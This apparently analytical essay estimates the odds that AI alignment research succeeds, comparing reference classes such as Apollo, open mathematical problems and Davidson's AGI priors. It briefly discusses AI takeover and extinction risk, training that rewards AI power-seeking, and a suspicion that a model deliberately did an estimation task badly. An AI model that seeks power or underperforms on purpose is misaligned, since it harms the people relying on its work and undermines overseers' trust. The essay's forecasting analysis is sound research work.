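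| All ambitious research programs | 400 | 10% | 6 points | 1.5 points | 6.2 points |
| Theoretical programs | 60 | 5% | 1 point | 2.8 points | 3.0 points |
| Small theoretical alignment agendas | 12 | 4% | 0 points | 5.7 points | 5.7 points |

The typical error from chance is √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*), where *r* is the success rate of the class and *n* is the number of cases. The combined error is the square root of the sum of the squares of the two errors.

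The middle class works best here, although it includes programs unrelated to AI. The narrowest class matches the new agenda perfectly, but with only 12 cases it cannot produce a figure near 4%. It would show no successes about 61% of the time, and otherwise at least one, which is a rate of 8% or more.

A real forecaster can calculate the errors from chance but not the errors from poor relevance, because that would require knowing the new agenda's true probability of success. Because of this reference class problem, the forecaster can only judge how relevant each class is, and perhaps give several of them some weight.

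Making many predictions helps. Suppose one hospital model gives each of 500 patients a 30% chance of returning within 12 weeks, and another gives the same patients a 10% chance. About 150 should return if the first model is right and about 50 if the second is. Roth and Tolbert show that the patients on whom two models disagree form a reference class, and that the outcomes in it will show that at least one of the models is wrong and help to correct it. After this process, the two models can't disagree much about many people.

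They stress that this does not solve the problem for a single case. If one forecaster gives an agenda a 10% chance of success and another gives it 0.1%, its failure would be only weak evidence against either forecast. Over sixty such agendas, the first forecaster would expect about six successes and the second probably none. A funder who records a probability for every grant could therefore eventually learn whose choice of class was better.

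### Whether any class fits AI catastrophe

Some critics think reference classes won't help with advanced AI, however carefully they are chosen. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that human extinction caused by AI has no reference class because it is unlike any other event. They place forecasts on a spectrum. At one end, past coin tosses are an excellent guide to future ones. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data, which is good enough for business. Political events are harder to forecast. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock notes that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency.

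Narayanan and Kapoor think AI catastrophe lies well beyond these. People have compared it with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but they say none of these comparisons bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. With asteroids, scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones using a physical model, but nobody has a model like that for AI.

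The best answer to reference class tennis is to build the classes and compare the estimates they produce. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff 2023) does this for the risk that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070. One class is species that met a newly intelligent rival, such as the large animals that died out soon after humans arrived. About 6.7% of the species in this class went extinct, averaged over several measures. Another class is other alleged threats to humanity, such as asteroids and engineered diseases, whose average estimated risk over fifty years is about 0.005%. Across all the classes and ways of combining them, the prior ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

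Freitas-Groff responds to the complaint about reference class tennis by arguing that some classes are more plausible than others, that their spread suggests a reasonable range, and that the exercise shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. Anyone very worried about extinction, for example, is probably relying on what humans did to other animals. Identifying that comparison gives the two sides something definite to discuss.

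The range is not much use as an estimate, though, because its ends differ by a factor of about 1,700. Freitas-Groff calls the work rough and dependent on subjective choices, and some of the figures come mostly from starting assumptions, since no invention has ever caused human extinction. The exercise counters the claim that reference classes are uninformative, but not the complaint that the resulting number is too uncertain to justify a costly law. This is the main complaint in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which allows that such forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers, a group that includes private funders of alignment research.

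The argument is much weaker against forecasts of research success. Human extinction has never happened, but thousands of ambitious research programs have started and ended, and in some of them researchers were looking for a method that might not exist. An alignment agenda is unusual among these programs but not unprecedented.

The same goes for a related argument about forecasting skill. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster and a rival who is identical except that they never give a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. But the forecasts in this example are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so very few involve rare events. Nearly all moonshots are unlikely to succeed, and a few hundred failures in a row would be enough to show that 1% was too high.

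The argument does apply to the last step, from a method that works on the AI systems researchers can study to one that keeps superhuman AI safe. Researchers can test whether a method still works as models grow stronger, but no past case includes that last step. A forecaster can therefore split the estimate in two. Suppose that past research programs support a 2% to 10% chance that an agenda reaches its technical goal, and that opinions on whether the result would then keep superhuman AI safe range from 10% to 90%. Multiplying the low figures gives 0.2%, and multiplying the high ones gives 9%. Better counts of past programs could narrow the first range but would do little to narrow the second, which is wider.

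## How rival analogies for alignment lead to different odds

A diagram by Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, places several of the comparisons people use on a scale of difficulty that runs from trivial through steam engine, Apollo and P vs NP to impossible. Curves above the scale show how strongly different groups believe that alignment lies at each point. P vs NP is the question in computer science of whether a computer that can check a solution quickly can always find one quickly. A completed Sudoku, for example, is easy to check, but filling one in can take a long time.

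Olah's scale measures difficulty, but a funder needs a probability. Apollo was extremely difficult and still succeeded, so to estimate the odds from a point on the scale, a funder also has to assume how much effort people will put in, how long they have, and whether they can recover from mistakes.

### Where researchers place alignment

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, puts himself close to the curve that Olah labelled "Anthropic". In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) writes that alignment could still be as hard as Apollo, and that researchers have seen little evidence to rule this out. He is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P vs NP, but thinks it could come close. If all that remained were to train away misbehaviour that people can easily detect, he would call the problem trivial or as hard as the steam engine.

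Hubinger expects worse because he thinks researchers have so far met only the easy versions of the main problems. People can still read what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable, and models that misbehave often reveal it in their written reasoning. In early 2024 he thought the most likely source of catastrophe was training AI on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, because these tasks reward gaining resources and power. He gave this a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic. By late 2025 developers had done little training of that kind, so he took the lack of a disaster as almost no evidence about the risk. The only estimate he lowered was for a model becoming misaligned just from learning to predict text, which went from 5–10% to 1–5%.

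One reader replied that we already have evidence about the hard parts, since today's AI shows that intelligence doesn't always look like ruthless optimisation. That evidence should get some weight, but most of it comes from systems trained in the way that worries Hubinger least.

Other researchers have become much more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at ARIA, which runs Safeguarded AI, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment makes no further progress. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is more cautious and says the field is still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman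 yet.

Dalrymple's figures are estimates of risk, which depends on more than how hard alignment is. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks the risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with international coordination and heavy investment in safety. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks that safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation. So two people could choose the same point on Olah's scale and still give very different odds that things go well.

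### Two meanings of "as hard as the steam engine"

Michael Dickens takes this further in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, arguing that people would probably still die in that case. He asks readers to imagine designing a steam-powered vehicle in 1765, knowing only about steam pumps, and dying if they get anything wrong. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built one in 1769 without brakes, which no pump had needed, and allegedly crashed it into a wall. Cugnot survived to improve the design, but the developer of a superhuman AI might lose control of it before finding an equally simple mistake. Dickens also worries that a developer who knows how to align an AI will skip the work to stay ahead of a competitor.

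Some readers thought Dickens had misread the scale. One took it as a rough count of person-hours, regardless of how people spend them. That count would include any extra work needed to get superhuman AI right the first time, so if that work is large, alignment is harder than the steam engine. Another thought the label was meant for worlds in which developers don't have to succeed on the first try. A reader also asked how Dickens got from "new flaws could appear at any step" to "they probably will", and the essay doesn't adequately justify that step. Dickens's off-the-cuff estimate of the chance of extinction from misalignment is 10% if alignment is easy and the methods carry over to superhuman AI.

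The disagreement greatly affects the odds. Suppose each attempt at a safe design has a 20% chance of working, independently of the others. Engineers who can make ten attempts then have an 89% chance of at least one success, compared with 20% for those who get only one. Steam engineers learned from boiler explosions for about two centuries, so their eventual success is weak evidence about the odds for people who must succeed without a single explosion.

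### Counting the work in person-years

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (Roger Dearnaley, 2026) treats the scale as a measure of effort and tries to put numbers on it. A person-year is one person's full-time work for a year.

| Problem | Period | Estimated person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry through Apollo | 1903–1972 | 3.3–3.7 million |
| P vs NP, so far | 1971–2026 | 3,000–6,000 |
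| P vs NP, until someone solves it | Unknown | 6,000–60,000 |
| Alignment, so far | 2001–2026 | 3,600–27,000 |

AI models produced most of these numbers. Dearnaley asked Claude Opus 4.5 for Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from a few guessed quantities. For alignment, several Claude and ChatGPT models started from a published count of full-time safety researchers and adjusted it for people the count had missed. The lowest estimate was 3,500 to 7,900 person-years, and the highest was 12,000 to 26,000. Dearnaley could not find a clear reason for the gap, and wondered whether one of the models was deliberately doing the task badly. He therefore took the lowest and highest figures and added some related work on how AI models learn. The total for P vs NP is his own guess, which he calls very arbitrary. It implies that researchers are 10% to 50% of the way to a solution.

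The steam engine figure is less certain than it looks in the table. At least two-thirds of it is boiler inspectors' work, which Claude estimated at 10,000–20,000 person-years. According to the accompanying note, there were 500 to 1,500 inspectors over 45 years. If that many had worked throughout, the total would be 22,500–67,500 person-years, so Claude's estimate makes sense only if there were far fewer inspectors in the early years. Without the inspectors, steam engine safety took 2,600–9,500 person-years, and alignment may already have had more than that.

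Dearnaley counted only safety work for steam engines but counted everything for rockets, because he found it hard to separate rocket safety from the rest of the engineering. About 97% of the rocketry total is NASA's work from 1958 to 1972. Apollo looks more than a hundred times harder than steam engine safety in the table partly because the table compares a whole industry with one branch of another.

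Dearnaley then asked what each field had achieved by the time it had received as much work as alignment has now:

| Person-years | Steam engine safety | Rocketry |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 | About 1870: safety valves in use, thermodynamics incomplete | About 1945: the V-2 could fly 200 miles |
| 10,000 | 1880–1890: close to done | About 1950: American tests of captured V-2s and plans for a better version |
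| 27,000 | 1895 or later: almost done or finished | About 1954: a new American missile had flown 200 miles |

He thinks alignment is further along than rocketry was after the same amount of effort, but not as far along as steam engine safety was. He therefore places it between the two on Olah's scale.

### Why Dearnaley doubts the extremes

Dearnaley rejects "trivial" as a rating of alignment's difficulty because people have worked on it for 25 years without finishing. He takes the comparison with P vs NP, at the other extreme, more seriously. Anyone who makes it, he says, should believe that much of today's research won't help to control superhuman AI, and that a solution needs some abstract advance that hardly anyone is working on. The total effort might then be no greater than for steam engine safety, but extra government spending, which sped up Apollo, wouldn't speed up this work much.

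Dearnaley doubts this because safety in most fields comes from adding many precautions and patching their gaps. He expects alignment to be more like air or nuclear safety than cryptography. He also doubts that controlling a mind requires methods too clever for that mind to understand. He gives himself as an example, since he knows how evolved brain chemistry makes him care about his family and is happy to go along with it.

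This is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI must reject its training. But it is weak evidence that people can give an AI the right motives in the first place. Dearnaley admits that he has never become a sperm donor, though it would have spread his genes, so evolution only partly produced what it was selecting for. He also accepts that there is a dangerous gap between an idea that worked on him and a tested method for superhuman AI.

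Another objection is that a person-year of research achieves more today than in 1870, thanks to better tools and faster communication. Dearnaley replied that he had based his view of how much work remains mainly on the last five years, when researchers already had those advantages. That answers the objection to his forecast, but not to his comparison with 1870, in which he treats person-years as equal in both centuries.

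The forecast hardly uses the person-years. Dearnaley's gut feeling is that alignment is about 10% done, or perhaps 20% leaving out painstaking detail work that AI might help with. He says the field is growing by about 20% a year, which would multiply the total work done by 2.5 in five years and bring alignment to 25% or 50% of the way. Over ten years, the same growth would multiply the total by 6.2. Alignment would then be 62% complete if it is 10% done now, but would finish in about nine years if it is 20% done, so whether it meets a ten-year deadline depends on which estimate is used.

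### P vs NP may not stay out of reach

P vs NP was still open on 3 December 2026, and specialists disagree about whether AI will settle it soon. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), posted that day, advised against expecting it to. A week earlier, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had written that for the first time he felt a proof was not far off, according to Basu and Sabin's *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (2026).

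Aaronson changed his mind partly because of progress on a related problem that Dearnaley had named as a promising line of attack. The problem concerns two formulas for combining the numbers in a square grid, the determinant and the permanent. The determinant is easy to compute, and mathematicians had long conjectured that the permanent is not. Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs of this conjecture on 23 November. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that people had seen the problem as a warm-up for P vs NP since the late 1970s. He also says nobody knows whether the P vs NP proof will take a day or a year.

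The P vs NP label on Olah's scale could therefore soon lose its usual meaning. If AI settles P vs NP in 2027, "as hard as P vs NP" will describe a problem that people failed to solve in more than half a century and AI solved in a few years. Someone who uses the comparison to argue that alignment is nearly hopeless should say whether they mean only that people can't solve alignment or that AI can't either.

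### From analogies to ten-year odds

Three simple comparisons show how far apart the odds can be:

| Comparison | Calculation | Chance of success within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo and the Manhattan Project, two successes out of two | (2 + 1) / (2 + 2) | 75% |
| An open problem with a 1% annual success rate | 1 − 0.99^10 | 9.6% |
| An open problem with a 0.1% annual success rate | 1 − 0.999^10 | 1.0% |

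The first row uses Laplace's rule, and each of those projects took less than ten years. The 1% rate is slightly above the rate at which mathematicians solved well-known problems before 2026, and 0.1% would suit a problem much harder than most of those.

The highest figure is 75 times the lowest, but only part of that gap comes from choosing between a project and an open problem. If we add the three Moon programs that ended without a landing, the record becomes two successes in five, and Laplace's rule gives 43%. Leaving out those failures therefore raises the estimate by a factor of about 1.75. Treating alignment as an open problem instead of a project lowers it from 43% to 9.6%, a factor of 4.5. The remaining factor of 9.6 depends on how hard an open problem we think alignment is. People who agree that alignment resembles unsolved mathematics can therefore give odds that differ by more than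 the gap between the mathematics and Apollo estimates.

Other assumptions also affect the odds. The next table starts from the open problem with a 1% annual rate, a ten-year deadline and constant effort, and changes one assumption at a time.

| What changes | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison: a 0.1% annual rate, or two remembered successes | 1.0% | 75% | 75 |
| Definition of success: one particular agenda out of sixty solves the problem, or anyone does | 0.17% | 9.6% | 57 |
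| Effort: constant, or growing by 50% a year | 9.6% | 68% | 7.1 |
| Deadline: five years, or twenty | 4.9% | 18% | 3.7 |

The second row assumes that sixty agendas have equal and independent chances, which affects the odds nearly as much as the analogy does. Comparing a single small agenda with Apollo changes the definition of success and the effort as well as the analogy. The resulting 75% is about 450 times the 0.17% for one agenda among sixty.

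The effort row assumes that every person-year adds the same chance of success. Dearnaley thinks the field should aim to grow 50% a year. At its current 20% growth, the ten-year chance would be about 23%. If alignment needs a rare insight, new researchers may add much less than the row assumes, so the effort row, like the choice of analogy, depends on whether such an insight is needed. The deadline has the smallest effect in the table over the range used here, Dearnaley's own guess of 5 to 20 years, though a wider range would increase it.

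### When the effort changes suddenly

People who forecast when open problems will be solved usually assume, without saying so, that future effort will resemble past effort. William Gasarch, who co-writes the Computational Complexity blog, has recorded three of his forecasts for a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In 2006 he expected a proof by 2011, and none came. In 2016 he expected one by 2026, which was right. But in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) admits that in January 2026 he still thought a proof would take another 10 to 20 years. OpenAI released one that October, along with 371 other results on the same day, as Aaronson (2026) describes in *The Mathocalypse*.

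Gasarch knew the problem well and had followed it for twenty years. His last forecast failed because the amount and kind of effort changed, and he could not have used the problem's own history to predict when that would happen.

The same change affected the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's mathematicians showed in September 2026 that solutions can break down, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The problem is on Smale's list, so AI settled four of the remaining 15 problems there in 2026, not the three counted earlier. That raises the annual rate from 22% to about 30%, which would give a problem a 97% chance of being solved within ten years.

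Comparing alignment with an open problem in mathematics used to suggest poor odds. With the 2026 rate of 97%, it suggests better odds than a comparison with Apollo does. That rate deserves little weight, because the easiest problems tend to be solved first and a computer can't check an alignment method the way it checks a proof. But the old rate of under 1% is no safer to use without an argument that AI will be little help with alignment.

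### Davidson's first-year probability

In 2021 Tom Davidson tried to handle this kind of disagreement for a different question, when people would build artificial general intelligence (AGI). He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and learned each year only how much effort the field had received and that nobody had built AGI yet. He asked how likely that person should think it is that AGI will be built by 2036.

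Davidson treated each year as a trial and used the lower starting chance described earlier, so that the estimate after *n* failed years is 1/(*N* + *n*). The hard part was choosing *N*. He drew on four reference classes:

| Reference class | Davidson's reasoning | Chance of AGI in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious field is trying to build | A 25% chance within 100 years, or more optimistically 50% within 50 years | 1 in 300 to 1 in 50 |
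| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Ten attempts under way, with fewer than one success expected every twenty years | Below 1 in 100 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in history | Below 1 in 130 |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | Share of open conjectures solved each year | About 1 in 170 |

Davidson considered the first class the most relevant, but its evidence was a list of 11 successes that took a median of 75 years. He recognised the selection bias and tried to allow for it in his cautious estimate. The conjectures had the best data, but he thought them the least relevant. He settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central figure, and called all the arguments for it fairly weak.

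The estimated chance of AGI by 2036 depended heavily on the first-year chance chosen. It was 1.5% for a first-year chance of 1 in 1,000, 4.2% for 1 in 300, and 8.9% for 1 in 100. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) mistakenly reports 4% as the first-year chance, when it is roughly the chance by 2036.

Davidson could also make the forecaster hold the starting estimate more firmly by adding imaginary successes. As Epoch AI explains, a forecaster who starts at 1 in 100 with one imaginary success moves to 1 in 200 after a hundred failures. With ten imaginary successes and the same starting chance, the estimate moves only to 1 in 110. Davidson found that this choice mattered little within the range he thought sensible, and that the starting date also mattered little when the first-year chance was low.

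Changing the unit of effort made more difference. Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted calendar years, 8% when he counted growth in total research effort, and 15% when he counted growth in the computing power behind the largest AI systems. After weighting these versions and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, he arrived at 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

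The method has become less useful as a forecast. If AI still falls short of Davidson's definition of AGI at the end of 2026, the calendar-year version will count six more failures, and its central estimate for 2036 will fall from 4.2% to 2.6%, mostly because fewer years remain. The method cannot account for AI's progress over those six years, which was enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Davidson knew about this weakness. He left out all evidence of how close AI was to the goal and meant the result as a prior to be updated with other evidence.

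### Applying the method to alignment

If we count from 2001, the year Dearnaley uses as the start of alignment research, the field has had 25 years without solving the problem. For a starting chance of 1/*N*, Davidson's formula puts the chance of success in the next ten years at

10 / (*N* + 25 + 10 − 1)

That gives 1.0% if the first-year chance was 1 in 1,000, 3.0% if it was 1 in 300, and 7.5% if it was 1 in 100. Starting in 2015 instead would raise the 3.0% figure only to 3.1%. These are the odds that anybody in the field succeeds, so the chance for any one agenda is lower.

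Counting effort instead of years raises the estimate. Suppose each percentage increase in a field's total effort brings the same chance of success, and total effort in an ordinary field grows by 4% a year. Ten years of 20% annual growth in alignment would then equal about 46 ordinary years, and the growth from one person-year in 2001 to 10,000 now would equal about 235 ordinary years of failure. With a starting chance of 1 in 300, the estimate is about 8%, compared with 3% when counting calendar years.

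Davidson's most relevant class also fits alignment less well than it fits AGI. The class contains technologies that experts considered feasible. Human brains already show that general intelligence is possible, but there is no comparable example of people reliably controlling something much more intelligent than themselves. A forecaster who thinks there is a 50% chance that no method exists should cut the 3% to about 1.4%.

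Alignment research also has a different deadline, because it has to succeed before superhuman AI arrives. Suppose alignment has a constant 1 in 325 chance of being solved each year, as the central version of the method implies. If superhuman AI has a 1 in 370 chance of arriving each year, Davidson's central figure for AGI after 2026, alignment comes first about 53% of the time. If that chance is 10%, alignment comes first only about 3% of the time. A forecaster who uses an old base rate for alignment and a current forecast for AI will get much worse odds than one who uses old base rates for both. Those worse odds are right only if AI's recent progress speeds up the arrival of superhuman AI much more than it speeds up alignment research.

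## Choosing among reference classes and combining them

Suppose a funder is considering a small theoretical alignment agenda and has three reference classes for it. Apollo and the Manhattan Project suggest a 75% chance of success within ten years, well-known open problems suggest 10%, and much harder open problems suggest 1%. These are slightly rounded odds from the rival analogies for alignment. The original odds were for somewhat different events, but for simplicity we can treat all three as estimates of the chance that this agenda reaches its goal.

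### Choosing the cases before seeing the rates

Before anyone works out a success rate, the funder can write down which features a past case must have, to avoid picking a convenient class. In the McKinsey podcast *How to take the ‘outside view’*, Dan Lovallo, who developed the idea of the outside view with Kahneman, recommends that the whole team, including its most senior decision maker, agree on the cases before seeing the answer. Otherwise someone who dislikes the answer can send the team back to find different cases.

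If a comparable program must have started before anyone knew whether its central method could exist, Apollo and the Manhattan Project of 1942 don't qualify, which leaves the success rates of 10% and 1%. If the rule requires only an ambitious technical goal and a deadline within ten years, both projects qualify and the 75% rate stays in. Choosing between these rules means deciding what makes research succeed, which the funder can debate without mentioning success rates.

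Writing the inclusion rule before looking up outcomes works less well when everyone already knows how the cases ended. Someone who wants Apollo in the class can write a rule that admits it without looking anything up. It helps if two people who disagree about the agenda have to agree on the rule. Using established categories also makes it harder to invent a class for the occasion. Robin Hanson, quoted in *Model Combination and Adjustment*, prefers categories that a substantial intellectual community has found useful.

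Lack of time is rarely a good excuse for skipping the exercise. In 2004 Kalev Sepp, a former American special forces officer, collected 53 past counterinsurgency campaigns to compare with the war in Iraq. McKinsey's *Taking the “outside view”* says it took him little more than 36 hours. Lovallo says 72 hours at one point in the podcast and 48 at another, but any of these would cost little compared with a large research grant.

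### Weighting cases by similarity

Instead of admitting or excluding a case, the funder can give it a weight. If *w* is the similarity of each class to the agenda and *r* is its success rate, the weighted estimate is

sum of (*w* × *r*) / sum of *w*

A funder who rates the similarity of the Apollo class at 2 out of 10 and each class of open problems at 6 gets (2 × 75% + 6 × 10% + 6 × 1%) / 14, or 15%. An optimist who rates them 6, 4 and 4 gets 35%. They can see where they disagree by comparing their ratings, but the formula can't determine whose ratings are better.

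*Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) tests whether using more cases and rating their similarity improves forecasts. In a study of private-equity investments, a reference class worked better than a few analogies the decision maker already knew. In a study of film revenues, forecasts that weighted past films by similarity beat regression models.

In the podcast, Lovallo describes the film study, in which participants saw only a film's poster and a line or two of description, and rated how much the film resembled each of 40 others. Forecasts that combined these ratings with facts such as the budget had an average error of 25%. The head of a film studio, when Lovallo showed him the results, said his own forecasts were off by 100% on average, and that he usually compared a new film with one other and never with more than two. But in his examples, films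 he expected to make $100 million made $50 million or $150 million. That is an error of 50% of the forecast, so the improvement was probably smaller than it sounds. The studio head turned down Lovallo's help because he didn't want evidence that he should have chosen different films.

Films differ greatly from alignment research. Studios release many films every year, box office revenue clearly measures how each one did, and people can judge from a poster which ones are alike. Nobody has shown that people can judge which research programs are alike in the ways that affect their odds of success.

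A study of conflicts comes closer to one-off research. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) asked experts to predict how eight real disputes had ended, including a nurses' pay claim, a hostile takeover and a confrontation between two countries over a dam. The researchers disguised most of the disputes and offered three to six possible outcomes for each. Some experts simply chose an outcome. Others listed as many similar disputes as they could, rated the similarity of each from 0 to 10, and noted which outcome it pointed to. The researchers then used the outcome indicated by each expert's most similar dispute as that expert's forecast.

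| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Experts without a method | 32% |
| Most similar analogy, all experts who listed any | 46% |
| Most similar analogy, experts who listed only one | 38% |
| Most similar analogy, experts who listed two or more | 56% |
| The experts' own predictions after listing analogies | 42% |
| Four ways of pooling all 210 analogies | 39–40% |

Experts who listed at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time, though that figure comes from only 23 forecasts. Letting experts overrule their own analogies did not help. In the 22 cases where an expert's prediction differed from what the analogies implied, the expert was right 25% of the time, while the researchers' rule would have been right 45% of the time.

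These results support asking advisers for several comparisons but not averaging them all, because pooling every analogy did worse than using the most similar one. Perhaps having several helped because the experts could discard the poor ones. The experts who could list more may also have known more about the dispute.

The overall improvement from 32% to 46% is less secure than it looks, because most of it came from two of the eight disputes, those over the dam and athletes' pay. In the other six, Green and Armstrong's method was correct about 36% of the time and unaided experts about 31%. The researchers also did not assign experts to the methods at random.

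Applying the study to moonshots raises another problem. Every dispute in the study had several plausible endings, so choosing the right one took some skill. But if 95% of agendas fail, a forecaster who always predicts failure will be right 95% of the time without helping a funder. A funder needs to know whether agendas given a 10% chance of success succeed more often than those given a 1% chance, and the study didn't test anything like that.

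*Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth* (Theising, Wied and Ziggel, 2022) cites two studies by Philip Tetlock's research group on using base rates to forecast world events. In the first, training that included base rates improved forecasters' performance in geopolitical tournaments, but the training also covered other things, so the result does not isolate the effect of base rates. The second linked the use of base rates to greater accuracy, but forecasters who use them may also be better in other ways. Tournament questions usually resolve soon enough for people to learn from their mistakes, whereas an alignment funder may wait ten years for one answer.

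### Testing a class on cases held back

The best way to choose a reference class is to test how well it would have predicted cases that weren't used to build it. This requires many past cases with known outcomes and a record of what forecasters could have known at the time. Theising and colleagues had both for the sales of 21,808 American firms from 1950 to 2019.

For each firm in each year, the researchers looked for earlier cases that resembled it on one measure, such as sales or profit margin. They required at least 20 cases in a class and used the distribution of those cases' later growth as the forecast. If the forecasts are well calibrated, about 10% of firms should end up in the bottom tenth of their forecast distribution, half below the median, and so on. They checked nine such points for 336 combinations of measure, class size and years of history.

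The best measure for forecasting growth over the next year was how much a firm's operating margin had changed over six years. Its forecasts missed the nine points by an average of only 0.17 percentage points. Grouping firms by narrow industry, which many analysts would try first, was the worst of the main methods, missing by about 1 percentage point. Industry groups are the sort of established category that Hanson recommends, so an established category is not necessarily a good guide to the odds.

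A follow-up, *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (Theising, 2024), compressed several measures into a smaller number and matched firms on those. This improved the results by 38% to 71%, depending on the forecast horizon.

These tests have two weaknesses that would matter for research programs. They include only firms still in the data at the end of the forecast period. Only 48% remained after ten years, so the ten-year results leave out many firms that failed or disappeared. Forecasts can also score well by being right on average, even if they barely distinguish one firm from another. If 5% of agendas succeed, a forecaster who gives every agenda a 5% chance would do very well on such a test but couldn't choose between agendas.

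A reference class can also give a poor forecast for an unusual member. In Theising and colleagues' example, 43 analysts expected Amazon's sales to grow by 14% to 23% in the year after 2018. Only about one in eight comparable firms had grown as fast as the most optimistic analyst predicted. Amazon's sales grew by about 20%, so the analysts had good reason to depart from the class.

Alignment has far too few finished agendas for a test like this, but we can try a crude one on the ten that ended without full success. The probability of ten failures is about one in a million if each agenda had a 75% chance of success, 35% if each had a 10% chance, and 90% if each had a 1% chance. A funder who had put equal weight on the three classes should now put almost none on the 75% class, about 28% on the 10% class and about 72% on the 1% class, which gives a weighted estimate of 3.5%.

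That counts too heavily against the higher rates, because most of the ten agendas ended quickly and successful ones may take longer. But even if all ten agendas still running on the 2023 list eventually succeed, the success rate would be ten out of 20, or 50%. The funder therefore has good reason to drop the 75% rate for agendas like these, but the test does little to show whether 10% or 1% is closer to the true rate.

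### Averaging several classes

If no test can show which reference class is best, the funder can average the estimates from several. *Multitudinous outside views*, an essay by a forecaster, recommends a similar approach, consulting many models, because nobody can say in advance which class is right. One of its examples is the life expectancy of the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un. One class is North Korean men, whose life expectancy is 68. Another is his family, in which his brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. The most relevant class may be dictators of small nuclear powers who know what happened to Libya's Muammar Gaddafi after he gave up his nuclear program, but Kim is its only member.

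Several outside views are better than one if their errors differ, because some of the errors will cancel out. They also show how uncertain the answer is, which a funder with only one class can easily miss. But the benefit shrinks when the classes share a source. Both classes of open problems here come from mathematics, so if mathematics is a poor guide to alignment, both will be wrong for the same reason.

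The way the funder averages them makes a large difference. With equal weights, the simple average is (75% + 10% + 1%) / 3, or 29%. The alternative is to average the odds geometrically. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the three classes give 3, 1/9 and 1/99. The funder multiplies them and takes the cube root:

(3 × 1/9 × 1/99)^(1/3) ≈ 0.15

Odds of 0.15 correspond to a probability of 0.15 / 1.15, or 13%.

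A simple average makes sense if one of the classes is right and the funder doesn't know which. For example, the agenda is like Apollo if the science behind it is ready, but the funder may not know whether it is. If the three classes are equally likely to be right, the chance of success is 29%. But anyone who uses this average should believe there is a one in three chance that a small theoretical agenda is as promising as Apollo was. Few people would believe that, and 25 of the 29 percentage points come from it.

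Geometric averaging makes more sense if all three classes are rough estimates of the same chance, each about equally likely to be too high or too low by a given factor. It stops a single high figure from dominating, but it gives very low figures a lot of influence. If the lowest class gave 0.01% instead of 1%, the simple average would hardly change, while the geometric average would fall from 13% to 3%. A class with a success rate of zero would make the geometric average zero regardless of the others, so a funder should never put a raw rate of zero from a small sample into this formula.

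Both rules count a comparison twice if it appears under two names. If the funder lists the Apollo class twice, the simple average rises from 29% to 40% and the geometric one from 13% to 24%, without any new evidence. One commenter on *Multitudinous outside views* thought that a forecaster should give less weight to models that are fragile, implausible or closely correlated with others. Another warned that the classes a person thinks of are a biased sample of those available. The essay's writer doubted that weights were the answer and thought a causal model would usually do better, but alignment has little data for building one.

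### Borrowing from a larger group

*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 61 articles, describes a study of 52 projects. In that study, narrower classes made the forecasts more accurate but less reliable, because each class contained fewer projects.

Partial pooling is a compromise between narrow and broad classes. It treats a small class as part of a larger group and moves its success rate towards the group's rate. The fewer cases the class has, the further its rate moves:

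estimate = (*s* + *k* × *g*) / (*n* + *k*)

The class has *s* successes in *n* cases, *g* is the success rate of the larger group, and *k* is the weight given to that rate, measured in cases. Laplace's rule is the same formula with *g* = 1/2 and *k* = 2, so it uses an imaginary larger group in which half the cases succeed.

The value of *k* should depend on how much the classes in the group really differ. If *v* is the variance of their true success rates, then

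*k* = *g* × (1 − *g*) / *v* − 1

Suppose 10% of all ambitious research programs succeed. If the classes' true success rates typically differ from this average by 10 percentage points, *v* is 0.01 and *k* is 8. If they typically differ by only 5 points, *k* is 35, because a class with an unusual record has probably been lucky or unlucky.

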